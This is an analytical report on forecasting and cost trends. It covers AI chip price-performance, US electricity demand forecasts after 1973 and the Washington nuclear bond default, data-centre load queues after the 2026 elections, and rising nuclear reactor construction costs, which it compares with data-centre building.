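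*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found slower growth between 2007 and 2025, at 1.41x a year for 16-bit calculations and 1.31x for 32-bit ones. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, and the team left out about a third of them for lack of data. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covered a wider range of hardware, was 1.30x.

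More expensive transistors have not stopped this growth, because silicon is only a small part of an AI chip's price. IBS expects a 2-nanometre wafer to cost $30,000. A wafer fits roughly 60 of the largest chips, so even if half of them were defective, each good one would cost about $1,000. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100, which is made on an older node, at $26,000. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit account for most of the rest.

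Most of the improvement in performance came from design. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down the roughly 5,000-fold growth in the peak speed of the company's chips from 2012 to 2024.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32x |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5x |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 to 4 nm | 3x |
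| Skipping zeros | 2x |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | 2x |

The total overstates the newest chips' advantage, because it compares 32-bit calculations in 2012 with 4-bit ones in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Nvidia for mixing number lengths, and calculate that a similar comparison from the company implies growth of 138 per cent a year. With the length held at 16 bits wherever the hardware allowed it, they find 62 per cent. The breakdown still shows how little of the gain came from manufacturing. In a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explained that the spacing of the wires, which matters more than the node names, had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three, whereas the names, 28 and 4 nanometres, suggest a sevenfold gain.

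### Gains that designers can make only once

To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits in each cuts the work to about a quarter. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Nvidia's 4-bit format limits the loss of precision by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor and cutting off rare extreme values. According to Dally, this makes it almost as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit format.

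Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Dally expects to go well below 4 bits and notes that some codes use less than one bit per symbol on average. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that number lengths can keep shrinking. The Epoch AI trend does not depend directly on shorter numbers, because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. If developers stopped moving to shorter numbers, growth in their usable computing power per dollar could slow even while the Epoch AI trend continued.

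Chips have already achieved most of the energy savings available from larger instructions. A processor spends energy on fetching and decoding each instruction, and in Dally's example this took 20 times as much energy as a single multiplication and addition. Nvidia's matrix instructions, which the company markets as tensor cores, each perform 128 or more operations at once. In current chips, fetching and decoding use about 11 per cent as much energy as the arithmetic, so eliminating this overhead would save only about a tenth of the total.

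Skipping zeros doubles the speed only if two in every four of a model's parameters are zero, and a further doubling would require a model that still works with even fewer nonzero parameters. Nvidia has also reassigned chip area from the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use to AI, and it has little of that area left to reassign. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit calculations.

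A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, and the largest AI chips already fill it. Packaging gets around this limit by joining separate pieces of silicon, and Nvidia's Blackwell combines two full-size pieces into one chip. Manufacturers can add more pieces this way, but each one costs money, so performance per chip rises far more than performance per dollar. Moore suggested in 1965 that large systems might be cheaper to build from smaller, separately packaged parts.

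High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor, was a bigger advance, because shrinking transistors helps much less with moving and storing data than with arithmetic. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a specialised processor, attributes the recent improvement in memory to this packaging rather than to new process nodes. But stacked memory is expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across Nvidia's data-centre chips, memory bandwidth per dollar has grown only about 8 per cent a year and capacity per dollar about 9 per cent. A company whose workload depends on memory therefore gains far less from each new generation than the 1.49x trend suggests.

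Google's TPU v6e, a specialised AI chip, delivers about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Part of that advantage arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75 per cent, so its chips sell for about four times what they cost to produce. Competition could bring prices down towards that cost over several years, but this would be a one-time gain in price-performance.

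Better manufacturing is the only source of gains in Dally's table that has come with every new node, and it contributed a threefold gain in 12 years, or only about 1.1x a year. Dally expects diminishing returns from manufacturing and more from design. In 2024 he foresaw another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving data less. If that improvement went entirely into price-performance, it would sustain growth of 1.49x a year for just under six years.

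## US electricity after 1973: how demand fell short of the forecasts

From 1920 to 1973, electricity consumption in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years. Utilities planned new power plants assuming this growth would continue. Over the three decades after 1973, growth averaged only about 2.4 per cent a year, and the industry took roughly ten years to correct its forecasts. By then it had begun, and often abandoned, many plants that its customers did not need. Demand growth slowed largely because electricity had stopped getting cheaper, not because utilities had reached a physical limit on generation.

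### The growth loop and how it broke

Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* describes a loop that drove the industry for most of the century. Larger generating units made electricity cheaper, lower prices encouraged people to use more of it, and rising consumption gave utilities a reason to order still larger units.

Part of the saving came from geometry. A pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam, but needs far less than nine times as much metal. One large turbine also needs fewer staff and less supporting equipment than two small ones. Samuel Insull, who built Chicago's electricity monopoly, installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929. Other utilities bought units of 1,000 megawatts in 1965 and 1,300 in 1972.

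Turbines also became more efficient as better alloys allowed hotter steam at higher pressure. Thomas Edison's 1882 power station turned 2.5 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the best plants reached about 40 per cent and the average plant about 33 per cent. In 2004 prices, a residential customer paid $5.44 per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970.

State regulation kept the loop going by giving each utility a monopoly and an almost certain income, so it could borrow cheaply to build the next plant.

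Efficiency stopped improving first. The plants that reached 40 per cent efficiency broke down so often that managers went back to ordering less efficient but more dependable ones. Then turbine blades distorted and furnaces developed faults in units above 1,000 megawatts, and utilities returned to smaller, proven designs.

Better technology made up for the rising cost of labour and materials until the oil crisis of 1973 made fuel more expensive and interest rates rose for an industry that borrowed heavily. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, puts the rise in electricity prices at about 4 per cent a year after inflation from 1970 to 1982. That made electricity about 60 per cent more expensive, after twenty years of falling real prices.

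Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1 per cent a year in 1960–72 to 2.6 per cent in 1973–82. The weak economy of the 1970s explains only part of this fall, because electricity use had grown about twice as fast as the economy in the 1960s but grew at about the same rate in the 1970s. The technology stopped delivering cheaper power, costs rose, and the demand growth that had depended on cheaper power ended a few years later.

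### Ten years of falling forecasts

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities set up after the blackouts of 1965, collected their forecasts every year. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), summarises the results from 1977 onwards. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of average growth over the ten years before each forecast, assuming growth of 7.1 per cent a year up to 1973 and 2.6 per cent a year after that.

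| Year of forecast | Utilities' forecast for the next ten years, per year | Average growth over the previous ten years, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 3.1% |

Demand grew by about 3 per cent a year in the 1980s, which compounds to 34 per cent over ten years. At the rate forecast in 1977, it would have risen by 74 per cent over the same length of time.

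The forecasts stayed close to the average growth rate of the previous ten years, though not all utilities used that rule. Even after an abrupt change, the old growth rate takes ten years to drop out of a ten-year average. Most utilities in the early 1970s extended the trend line without allowing for prices or the state of the economy. *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), found that many small utilities still relied on trend analysis, while large ones used more complex methods.

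Even with better methods, forecasters would have had to judge whether slower growth in demand would last. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors of 1974 to 1983 to an unexpected economic slowdown and to prices. Utilities had either expected electricity to become cheap again or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to higher prices. For years they could treat slow growth as a short-lived effect of the oil crisis. The industry's research institute was still forecasting "robust growth" in the EPRI Journal (1977), four years after growth had slowed.

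Power plants take years to build, so the old forecasts kept affecting supply after utilities had dropped them. Generating capacity rose by almost 50 per cent between 1973 and 1982 despite many cancellations. The reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, rose from about 21 per cent to a peak of about 37 per cent. Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units from 1972 to 1983, and fewer than half as many coal units. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists five main reasons for the cancellations and delays, with slower demand first and difficulty in raising money second. The yearly cost of financing new plants grew from about $10 billion in 1970 to more than $28 billion in 1982, and utilities had to raise over two-thirds of that from outside investors.

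The forecasters then overcorrected. By 1989 their ten-year forecast of demand growth had fallen to 1.9 per cent a year, although demand was growing by about 3 per cent. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) found that every NERC forecast since 1983 that could be checked was too low. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, points to an incentive for utilities to forecast slightly low, which protected them from pressure to commit to another large plant. Hudson also doubted the precision that NERC claimed. In 1992 NERC gave an 80 per cent chance that peak demand would grow by between 0.7 and 2.9 per cent a year, though in about a decade its central forecast had fallen by more than the width of that range.

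In the 2010s forecasters went back to overestimating demand. An analysis by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, found that forecasts had been too high by about 1 per cent for each year ahead, Utility Dive reported, so a ten-year plan would provide about 10 per cent too much electricity.

### The Washington bond default

The best-known forecasting failure was in the Pacific Northwest, where demand had grown by 7 per cent a year for two decades on cheap hydropower. Forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed this growth would continue, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River's dams, expected the region to run out of good dam sites by 1975. In 1968 it announced a programme to build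 20 nuclear and two coal plants with its customers by 1990.

Five of the nuclear plants went to the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a consortium of public utilities. According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning body, the consortium had little experience. It had built a 27.5-megawatt dam and a generating plant that ran on steam from a government reactor. Time reported that many of its board members were farmers and small businessmen with no background in nuclear power.

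For the first three plants, Bonneville took over the utilities' shares of the debt and recovered the money through its own electricity rates, so customers across the region backed the bonds. A 1972 tax rule prevented this arrangement for later plants. WPPSS went ahead with plants 4 and 5 anyway, and in July 1976 it signed contracts that required 88 utilities to pay even if the plants never produced any power.

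The forecasts behind those contracts were partly circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which passed them to a regional committee. The committee added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. By 1976 the committee expected growth of 4.9 per cent a year, later cut to 3.9. Both figures were well below the old 7 per cent but still much too high.

Better forecasts were available before the utilities signed. An independent study for the city of Seattle concluded that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive, and that conservation could meet most of the city's future needs. Seattle's council voted to stay out of plants 4 and 5 in the same month that the other utilities joined. An engineering firm working for Bonneville found that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth of the cost of supplying it from new nuclear plants, but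 Bonneville withheld the report until October.

The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981, as reactors across the country became more expensive and took longer to build. WPPSS avoided charging the utilities during construction by borrowing the money to pay interest on its earlier bonds. By its last bond sale for plants 4 and 5, in March 1981, it was spending 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed on interest.

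Bonneville raised its rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, to more than six times their original level, while the region's electricity consumption fell. The growth loop had reversed, with the cost of the new plants pushing up prices and higher prices reducing the need for the plants.

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) stopped work on nuclear plants 4 and 5 in 1981 and abandoned them in January 1982. In April 1983, officials and utilities agreed on a tentative rescue plan, but the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) described final approval as unlikely. In June, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign their contracts for the plants. It also held that the contracts did not oblige them to pay for a terminated project, according to Financial History (2022).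 The Christian Science Monitor (1983) reported that WPPSS formally defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds on 25 July, when the trustee bank demanded payment. It was the largest US municipal default up to that time, and the bonds lost nearly 90 per cent of their value.

WPPSS completed only plant 2, which opened in 1984 and still runs. It had stopped work on plants 1 and 3 when they were 65 and 76 per cent complete. In 2020 Bonneville paid about $87 million for those two unfinished plants, and its customers will be paying off the debt on the first three plants until 2044.

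The utilities began so many plants because of the demand forecast, but the forecast was only one cause of the disaster. Even if demand had grown as expected, the power would have cost several times what WPPSS had promised. The default also depended on a court decision that neither the lenders nor the engineers had expected. Because demand grew slowly, nobody needed the plants badly enough to pay for those mistakes.

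### The internet-electricity claim of 1999

Peter Huber and Mark Mills made a similar forecast about computers in a 1999 Forbes article headlined "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming". They predicted that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade. Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8 per cent of American electricity. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked his assumptions and arrived at about 1 per cent.

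Computing grew rapidly, as forecast, but each unit of computing came to need far less energy. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at the same laboratory estimated that the electricity use of American data centres nearly doubled from 2000 to 2005, then rose by 24 per cent from 2005 to 2010 and by only about 4 per cent from 2010 to 2014. Operators had learned to run many programs on one server and had moved work into large facilities with much more efficient cooling. Servers also used less power when idle.

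Some of these savings were available only once. A facility that already uses little energy for cooling cannot save much more there, and a busy server has little idle time left to use. Shehabi's team later estimated that data centres used 1.9 per cent of American electricity in 2018 and 4.4 per cent in 2023, as companies installed large numbers of AI chips. Efficiency had held back growth for about a decade. Anyone who took the flat years as the new trend therefore underestimated later demand, the opposite of Huber and Mills's error.

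### Load forecasts for data centres

Forecasts of demand for grid electricity are now rising every year. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) found that the five-year forecast for growth in peak demand rose from 24 to 166 gigawatts in three years. Total consumption was forecast to grow by 5.7 per cent a year, the same rate that utilities forecast in 1977.

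Utilities in the 1970s forecast demand by extending past trends, but today's forecasts depend heavily on applications for power. A developer that wants power for a data centre joins a utility's queue, which the utility uses to estimate future load. Some developers apply to several utilities for the same project and later withdraw all but one application. In Texas, the queue for large connections, nearly all of them for data centres, reached 474 gigawatts in 2026, about five times the grid's peak demand. In *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, Zeitlin compares this with an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that developers had about 25 gigawatts under construction in the state.

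AEP Ohio, a utility serving the fast-growing Columbus area, provides a partial test of how much of such a queue is serious. In 2025 it tightened its requirements for data-centre applicants, and its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The 17 gigawatts that dropped out, about the capacity of all Oregon's power plants, were not necessarily all duplicates, since some developers may have had real projects they could not finance on the new terms. But a planner who relied on the original queue would have prepared for more than twice the load that applicants were willing to back.

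Nieboer (2026), an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, explains in *Election Aftershocks* that a queue can even grow because data centres are becoming harder to build. A developer that needs five sites has to apply for about ten if half of its applications succeed, and for twenty if only a quarter do. Extra applications cost much less than a shortage of power. Nieboer puts a developer's costs before construction at under $1 million per megawatt. Having the chips but no electricity for a year costs between $8.4 million and $14.7 million per megawatt.

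In November 2026, Texas, Ohio and Georgia elected governors who had promised to pause new data centres. Estimates of the capacity at risk vary just as widely. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts 158.6 gigawatts in states whose current or incoming governor supports a pause. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) cites a GLJ Research analyst who considered about 13 gigawatts in Texas immediately exposed.

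Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, and that another year of pauses would raise the total to more than 10. The larger estimates count announced projects in the affected states, many of which would probably never have gone ahead, whereas Rystad Energy first removes the unlikely ones. It expects developers to build 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030, and thinks slow construction will delay far more capacity than the pauses will.

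Even the discounted forecast implies very fast growth, and much of that capacity is already being built. Dabbs's *The election's data center glitch* quotes a research note that says developers have 86 gigawatts under construction. Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America's Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) puts operating capacity nationwide at 62.7 gigawatts, so finishing only what is under construction would more than double it.

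### Where the comparison with the 1970s fails

In the 1970s the demand that failed to appear was spread over millions of households and businesses, and utilities could not have asked each one to commit to its future consumption. Today most of the new load comes from a small number of companies, which can sign contracts and post collateral. In Virginia, data centres that sign from January 2027 will have to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt campus. Nieboer compared ten utilities' terms for large customers and found that eight bill for 70 to 90 per cent of the contracted power even if the customer doesn't use it.

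Such contracts are much better evidence of future demand than a trend line, and they move part of the risk from households to the data-centre companies. But like the WPPSS contracts, they are worth little if the buyer can't pay. Because there are few buyers, one company's trouble can also affect several grids at once. Cleanview found that OpenAI had more planned capacity at stake in the 2026 elections than any other company.

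Another difference is that supply is tighter now. Utilities entered the 1970s slowdown with a reserve margin of about 21 per cent and many plants under construction. WHYY's *Data center growth could mean blackouts in coming years* reports that the grid operator PJM, which serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has failed in two recent auctions to secure enough generating capacity to meet its own reliability standard. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that by 2030 supply could fall short six times in ten years, compared with a target of once. Power equipment is also scarce. If the load forecasts prove too high, the shortage would first shrink, and plants would sit idle only if the error were large or utilities kept building after demand had weakened.

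Data centres are also much less sensitive to the price of electricity than the customers of the 1970s were. A data centre that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 million at $100 each. By Nieboer's estimate, leaving its chips idle for that year would cost roughly 10 to 17 times as much. A price rise like that of the 1970s would therefore be unlikely to persuade an AI company to switch its chips off. The company's demand for power is more likely to fall because its customers pay too little for AI, or because investors stop financing the expansion.

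Households still react to higher bills, and they can do so by voting as well as by using less electricity. In November 1981, Washington State voters approved a measure requiring a public vote before the state's utilities could finance large new power plants. In November 2026, voters approved limits on data centres in 44 of 45 local votes.

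## Nuclear power: how construction became slower and more expensive

Slower growth in electricity demand hurt both coal and nuclear plants in the 1970s, but nuclear plants also became much slower and more expensive to build. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a coal plant took about five years to build throughout the decade. A nuclear plant with a construction permit from the late 1960s took five to seven years, and one with a permit from the early 1970s took about ten. The cost of a typical reactor, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest, rose from $430 per kilowatt for plants finished in 1971 to $1,725 for those due for completion in the mid-1980s.

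### Orders and cancellations

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 commercial reactors from 1953 to 1978 and later cancelled 124 of them. The table groups yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Period | Orders | Cancellations | Reactors licensed for full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 0 | 9 |
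| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 41 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| 1985–1996 | 0 | 11 | 32 |

Reactor orders peaked at 42 in 1973, then fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. This drop came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the best-known explanation for the industry's decline. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculate that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations also came before the accident.

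The number of working reactors kept growing until 1990, when it reached 112, because utilities were still finishing plants from the earlier boom. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply half of American electricity by the end of the century (Davis, *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, 2011), but the actual share was about 20 per cent.

Other countries had a similar boom and a later decline. Worldwide, reactor additions peaked in 1984 and 1985, when more than 30 began supplying power each year.

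### How a reactor came to take ten years

Utilities committed to large reactors before anyone had much experience running them. The demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s produced at most a couple of hundred megawatts. From 1964 to 1967 utilities bought plants of 600 to 800 megawatts, and soon afterwards they were buying plants of about 1,000. By the end of 1967 they had ordered 78 reactors, but only 15 were in operation, with an average capacity of 180 megawatts. By the time a flaw appeared in one large plant, dozens of others were already under construction.

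Safety rules changed while plants were being built. A court ruling on environmental reviews, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and the Three Mile Island accident led to new requirements. Builders had to replace pipe supports that cost a few hundred dollars with earthquake-resistant ones that cost many thousands. Quality-control procedures alone doubled or tripled the price of some structural steel.

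Site labour per kilowatt rose about sixfold, from 3.5 hours of manual work for a plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 for the average plant due in 1982–85. Some of the increase was additional work, but much of it was waiting. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites interviews suggesting that manual workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours because they lacked materials and tools, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other trades.

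Longer construction also meant more interest. If the owner borrows the construction cost in equal instalments at the end of each year, for n years at interest rate r, then:

final cost = (construction cost ÷ n) × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r

A delay in building a nuclear plant is most expensive when it comes late, after the owner has spent most of the money. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, a plant with a construction cost of $6 billion has a final cost of $7.3 billion if construction takes six years, and $9.5 billion if the same work takes 12. If the owner completes the plant in six years but then waits another six for permission to run it, interest accumulates on the whole sum and the final cost reaches $11.6 billion.

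By the early 1980s, electricity from a typical new nuclear plant would probably have cost more over the plant's lifetime than electricity from a typical coal plant. Utilities already had more capacity than they needed, so they had little reason to order another reactor.

The builders' own cost estimates had been too low. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compares estimated and actual costs for 75 reactors. The figures are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest to pay.

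| Construction began | Reactors | Utilities' estimate, 2006 dollars per kW | Actual cost, 2006 dollars per kW | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 612 | 1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 741 | 2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 829 | 2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 1,220 | 3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 1,263 | 4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 1,630 | 4,377 | 169% |

Utilities raised their estimates for almost every new group of plants, but actual costs rose faster. The estimate for plants begun in 1976–77 was still lower than the actual cost of those begun eight years earlier. The smaller overrun in the last row may be misleading, because the data cover only reactors finished by 1986, which leaves out the slowest projects.

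### Costs that rose with experience

Engineers usually expect a product to become cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. They measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles:

cost ∝ (cumulative output)⁻ᵇ, so learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

Guidelines for estimating the cost of new reactors commonly assume learning rates of 2 to 6 per cent. Eash-Gates and colleagues fitted the formula to 107 American reactors and found a rate of minus 115 per cent, meaning that costs multiplied by 2.15 each time capacity doubled. They also examined the four standard designs that utilities had built in large numbers, to check for savings within individual designs that the average might not show. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

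New rules and other changes arrived in the same years as the new plants, so this result does not prove that experience makes reactors more expensive. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* reports that the energy economist Charles Komanoff analysed plants under construction in the early 1980s and found that estimated costs were 8 to 10 per cent lower for each site the same utility had built before. Companies learned from their own projects, but other changes raised costs by more than this learning saved.

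Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987 to find what had made it more expensive. The reactor itself had barely changed, and indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 per cent of the increase.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. From 1976 to 1987 its design stayed the same, but workers installed 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour. After 1987 much of the cost increase came from a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. The researchers attribute roughly 30 per cent of the building's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety supervision that directly interrupted the work. That share is approximate because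 they used their own judgement to match changes in productivity to causes. The containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's.

*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) uses a broader measure, the full cost of each unit of electricity leaving the plant. It compares the costs of 99 American reactors with projections for the next generation. Koomey and Hultman argue that anyone projecting a cost far from the historical median should have to justify it more thoroughly, a standard the 1976–77 estimates in the table above would not have met.

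### France's standard designs

France avoided many of the American problems. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of the same design and managed the construction sites itself, with thousands of its own engineers. Safety regulation was stable, and public opposition had little influence. French reactors took a mean of 76 months to build, compared with 108 for the American reactors that Koomey and Hultman studied. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) shows that costs still rose.

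| Series | Size | Reactors | Mean construction time | Cost, thousand 1998 francs per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 6 | 63 months | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 900 MW | 18 | 65 months | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 900 MW | 10 | 67 months | 6.5 |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 months | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 months | 8.4 |
| N4 | 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 months | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler had no published costs for individual reactors, so he inferred these figures from yearly spending and construction dates. He attributes the rise mainly to design changes. EDF wanted larger units, French manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted a reactor of its own, which became the N4. He considers safety improvements a minor cause.

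Lower-than-expected demand also slowed construction. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) notes that planners in 1973 expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. With fewer orders, EDF stretched out construction after 1981 to keep its workforce and suppliers busy.

Grubler estimated that even the three 900-megawatt series became a third more expensive. Escobar Rangel and Leveque used figures from the French Court of Auditors and found a smaller overall increase. They also found that larger models cost more, but that building the same model repeatedly brought costs down.

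### The dispute over which costs to count

Both countries are prominent in the literature partly because they have usable data. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. They found that cost increases were much milder in many countries than in the United States and that costs fell continuously in South Korea, and concluded that rising costs were not inherent to nuclear technology. The Breakthrough Institute, the research group where two of the three worked, notes in a summary of the same title that South Korea began with large imported designs and that a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants.

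In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected first to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. In the worked example above, doubling the construction time raises the final cost by 29 per cent but leaves the overnight cost unchanged. Overnight costs help show whether the technology itself became more expensive, but they omit much of what a delay costs the buyer.

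The critics also rejected some of the data. Lovering and colleagues had taken the French total of €73 billion from the Court of Auditors, the source Escobar Rangel and Leveque also used. According to Koomey and colleagues, that total left out €10 billion of construction-related expenses, and the full cost including interest was €106 billion. South Korea was the only country whose overnight costs had fallen in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. The critics also considered the small early American reactors irrelevant to the cost of large modern ones.

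The objection about interest is strong, and the missing audit makes the size of South Korea's savings uncertain. The complaint that outsiders could not check the dataset is much weaker now that the Breakthrough Institute offers the data for download. More importantly for forecasting, neither side would support using one country's record as the base rate for every large construction project. Lovering and colleagues wrote that nuclear power has no single learning rate, and their critics replied that each country's trend depends on its own institutions.

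### Recent projects in the West and in China

Western countries built few reactors after 1990 and lost much of their experience in building them. In 2005 builders in Finland began Olkiluoto 3, which they expected to finish in 2009 for about $2,800 per kilowatt. Inspectors found that the concrete in its foundation was too porous, and regular operation did not begin until 2023. France began Flamanville 3, a reactor of the same design, in 2007 and planned to complete it in 2011, but it did not supply power to the grid until December 2024.

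In the United States, the owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and VC Summer installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, even though the design used prefabricated modules to save labour on site.

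China usually builds a reactor in five to seven years. It also completed two reactors of the Olkiluoto design at Taishan in about nine years each, half the time Finland needed. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025) finds that Chinese construction costs per unit of capacity have halved since 2000. It credits standard designs, domestic suppliers, coordinated regulation and a long-term commitment to further orders. Independently verified cost data from China are scarce, but construction times are much easier to check, and they are enough to show that reactors need not be slow to build.

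### Reactors and data centres as construction projects

Data centres are much quicker to build than nuclear plants. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to bring a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips into operation in a former factory in Memphis. At Abilene in Texas, construction of a campus for OpenAI began on an empty site in June 2024, and the first buildings were running by September 2025. Both projects were faster and more prominent than most, and neither time includes the whole search for land and power. Even so, a builder can learn from one site and apply the lesson at the next within a year or two.

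Even when construction times are short, companies can expand before they have learned from earlier projects. If the computing power of the chips sold annually grows 2.5x per year, it grows about sixfold during a two-year build. Total reactor orders in the United States grew less than fivefold in the five years from the end of 1964 to the end of 1969. Newer chips do more work per watt, so data centres' power capacity grows more slowly than their computing power. But their designs also change with each chip generation, as racks need more power and liquid cooling. A developer can therefore commit to several large sites before discovering a fault in the first.

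The main difference from nuclear power is that AI chips and servers are mass-produced in factories, so low productivity on building sites affects only part of a data centre's cost. Koomey and colleagues distinguish technologies that become cheaper through mass production, such as solar panels, from those that become cheaper through larger units, as engineers hoped reactors would. Mass production has worked far better in recent decades. However, a data centre's building, cooling system and grid connection still require site work, as do the power plants that supply it.

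Interest during construction is also a smaller problem. Under the earlier formula, a two-year build at 8 per cent adds 4 per cent to the cost, compared with 22 per cent for a six-year build. However, idle chips lose value much faster than an idle reactor. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, chips that wait a year for electricity lose about a third of their value relative to new ones. A developer can limit this loss by scheduling deliveries for when the power is ready.

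New rules could delay data centres too, and the governors who promised pauses in 2026 show that local opposition can spread to state policy. A pause would mostly affect sites where construction has not started. Reactor builders, by contrast, often had to change partly built plants, because a design flaw in one reactor could be a danger in others. A cooling fault in a data centre usually stops the computers without endangering people nearby, so regulators have less reason to order changes at other sites.

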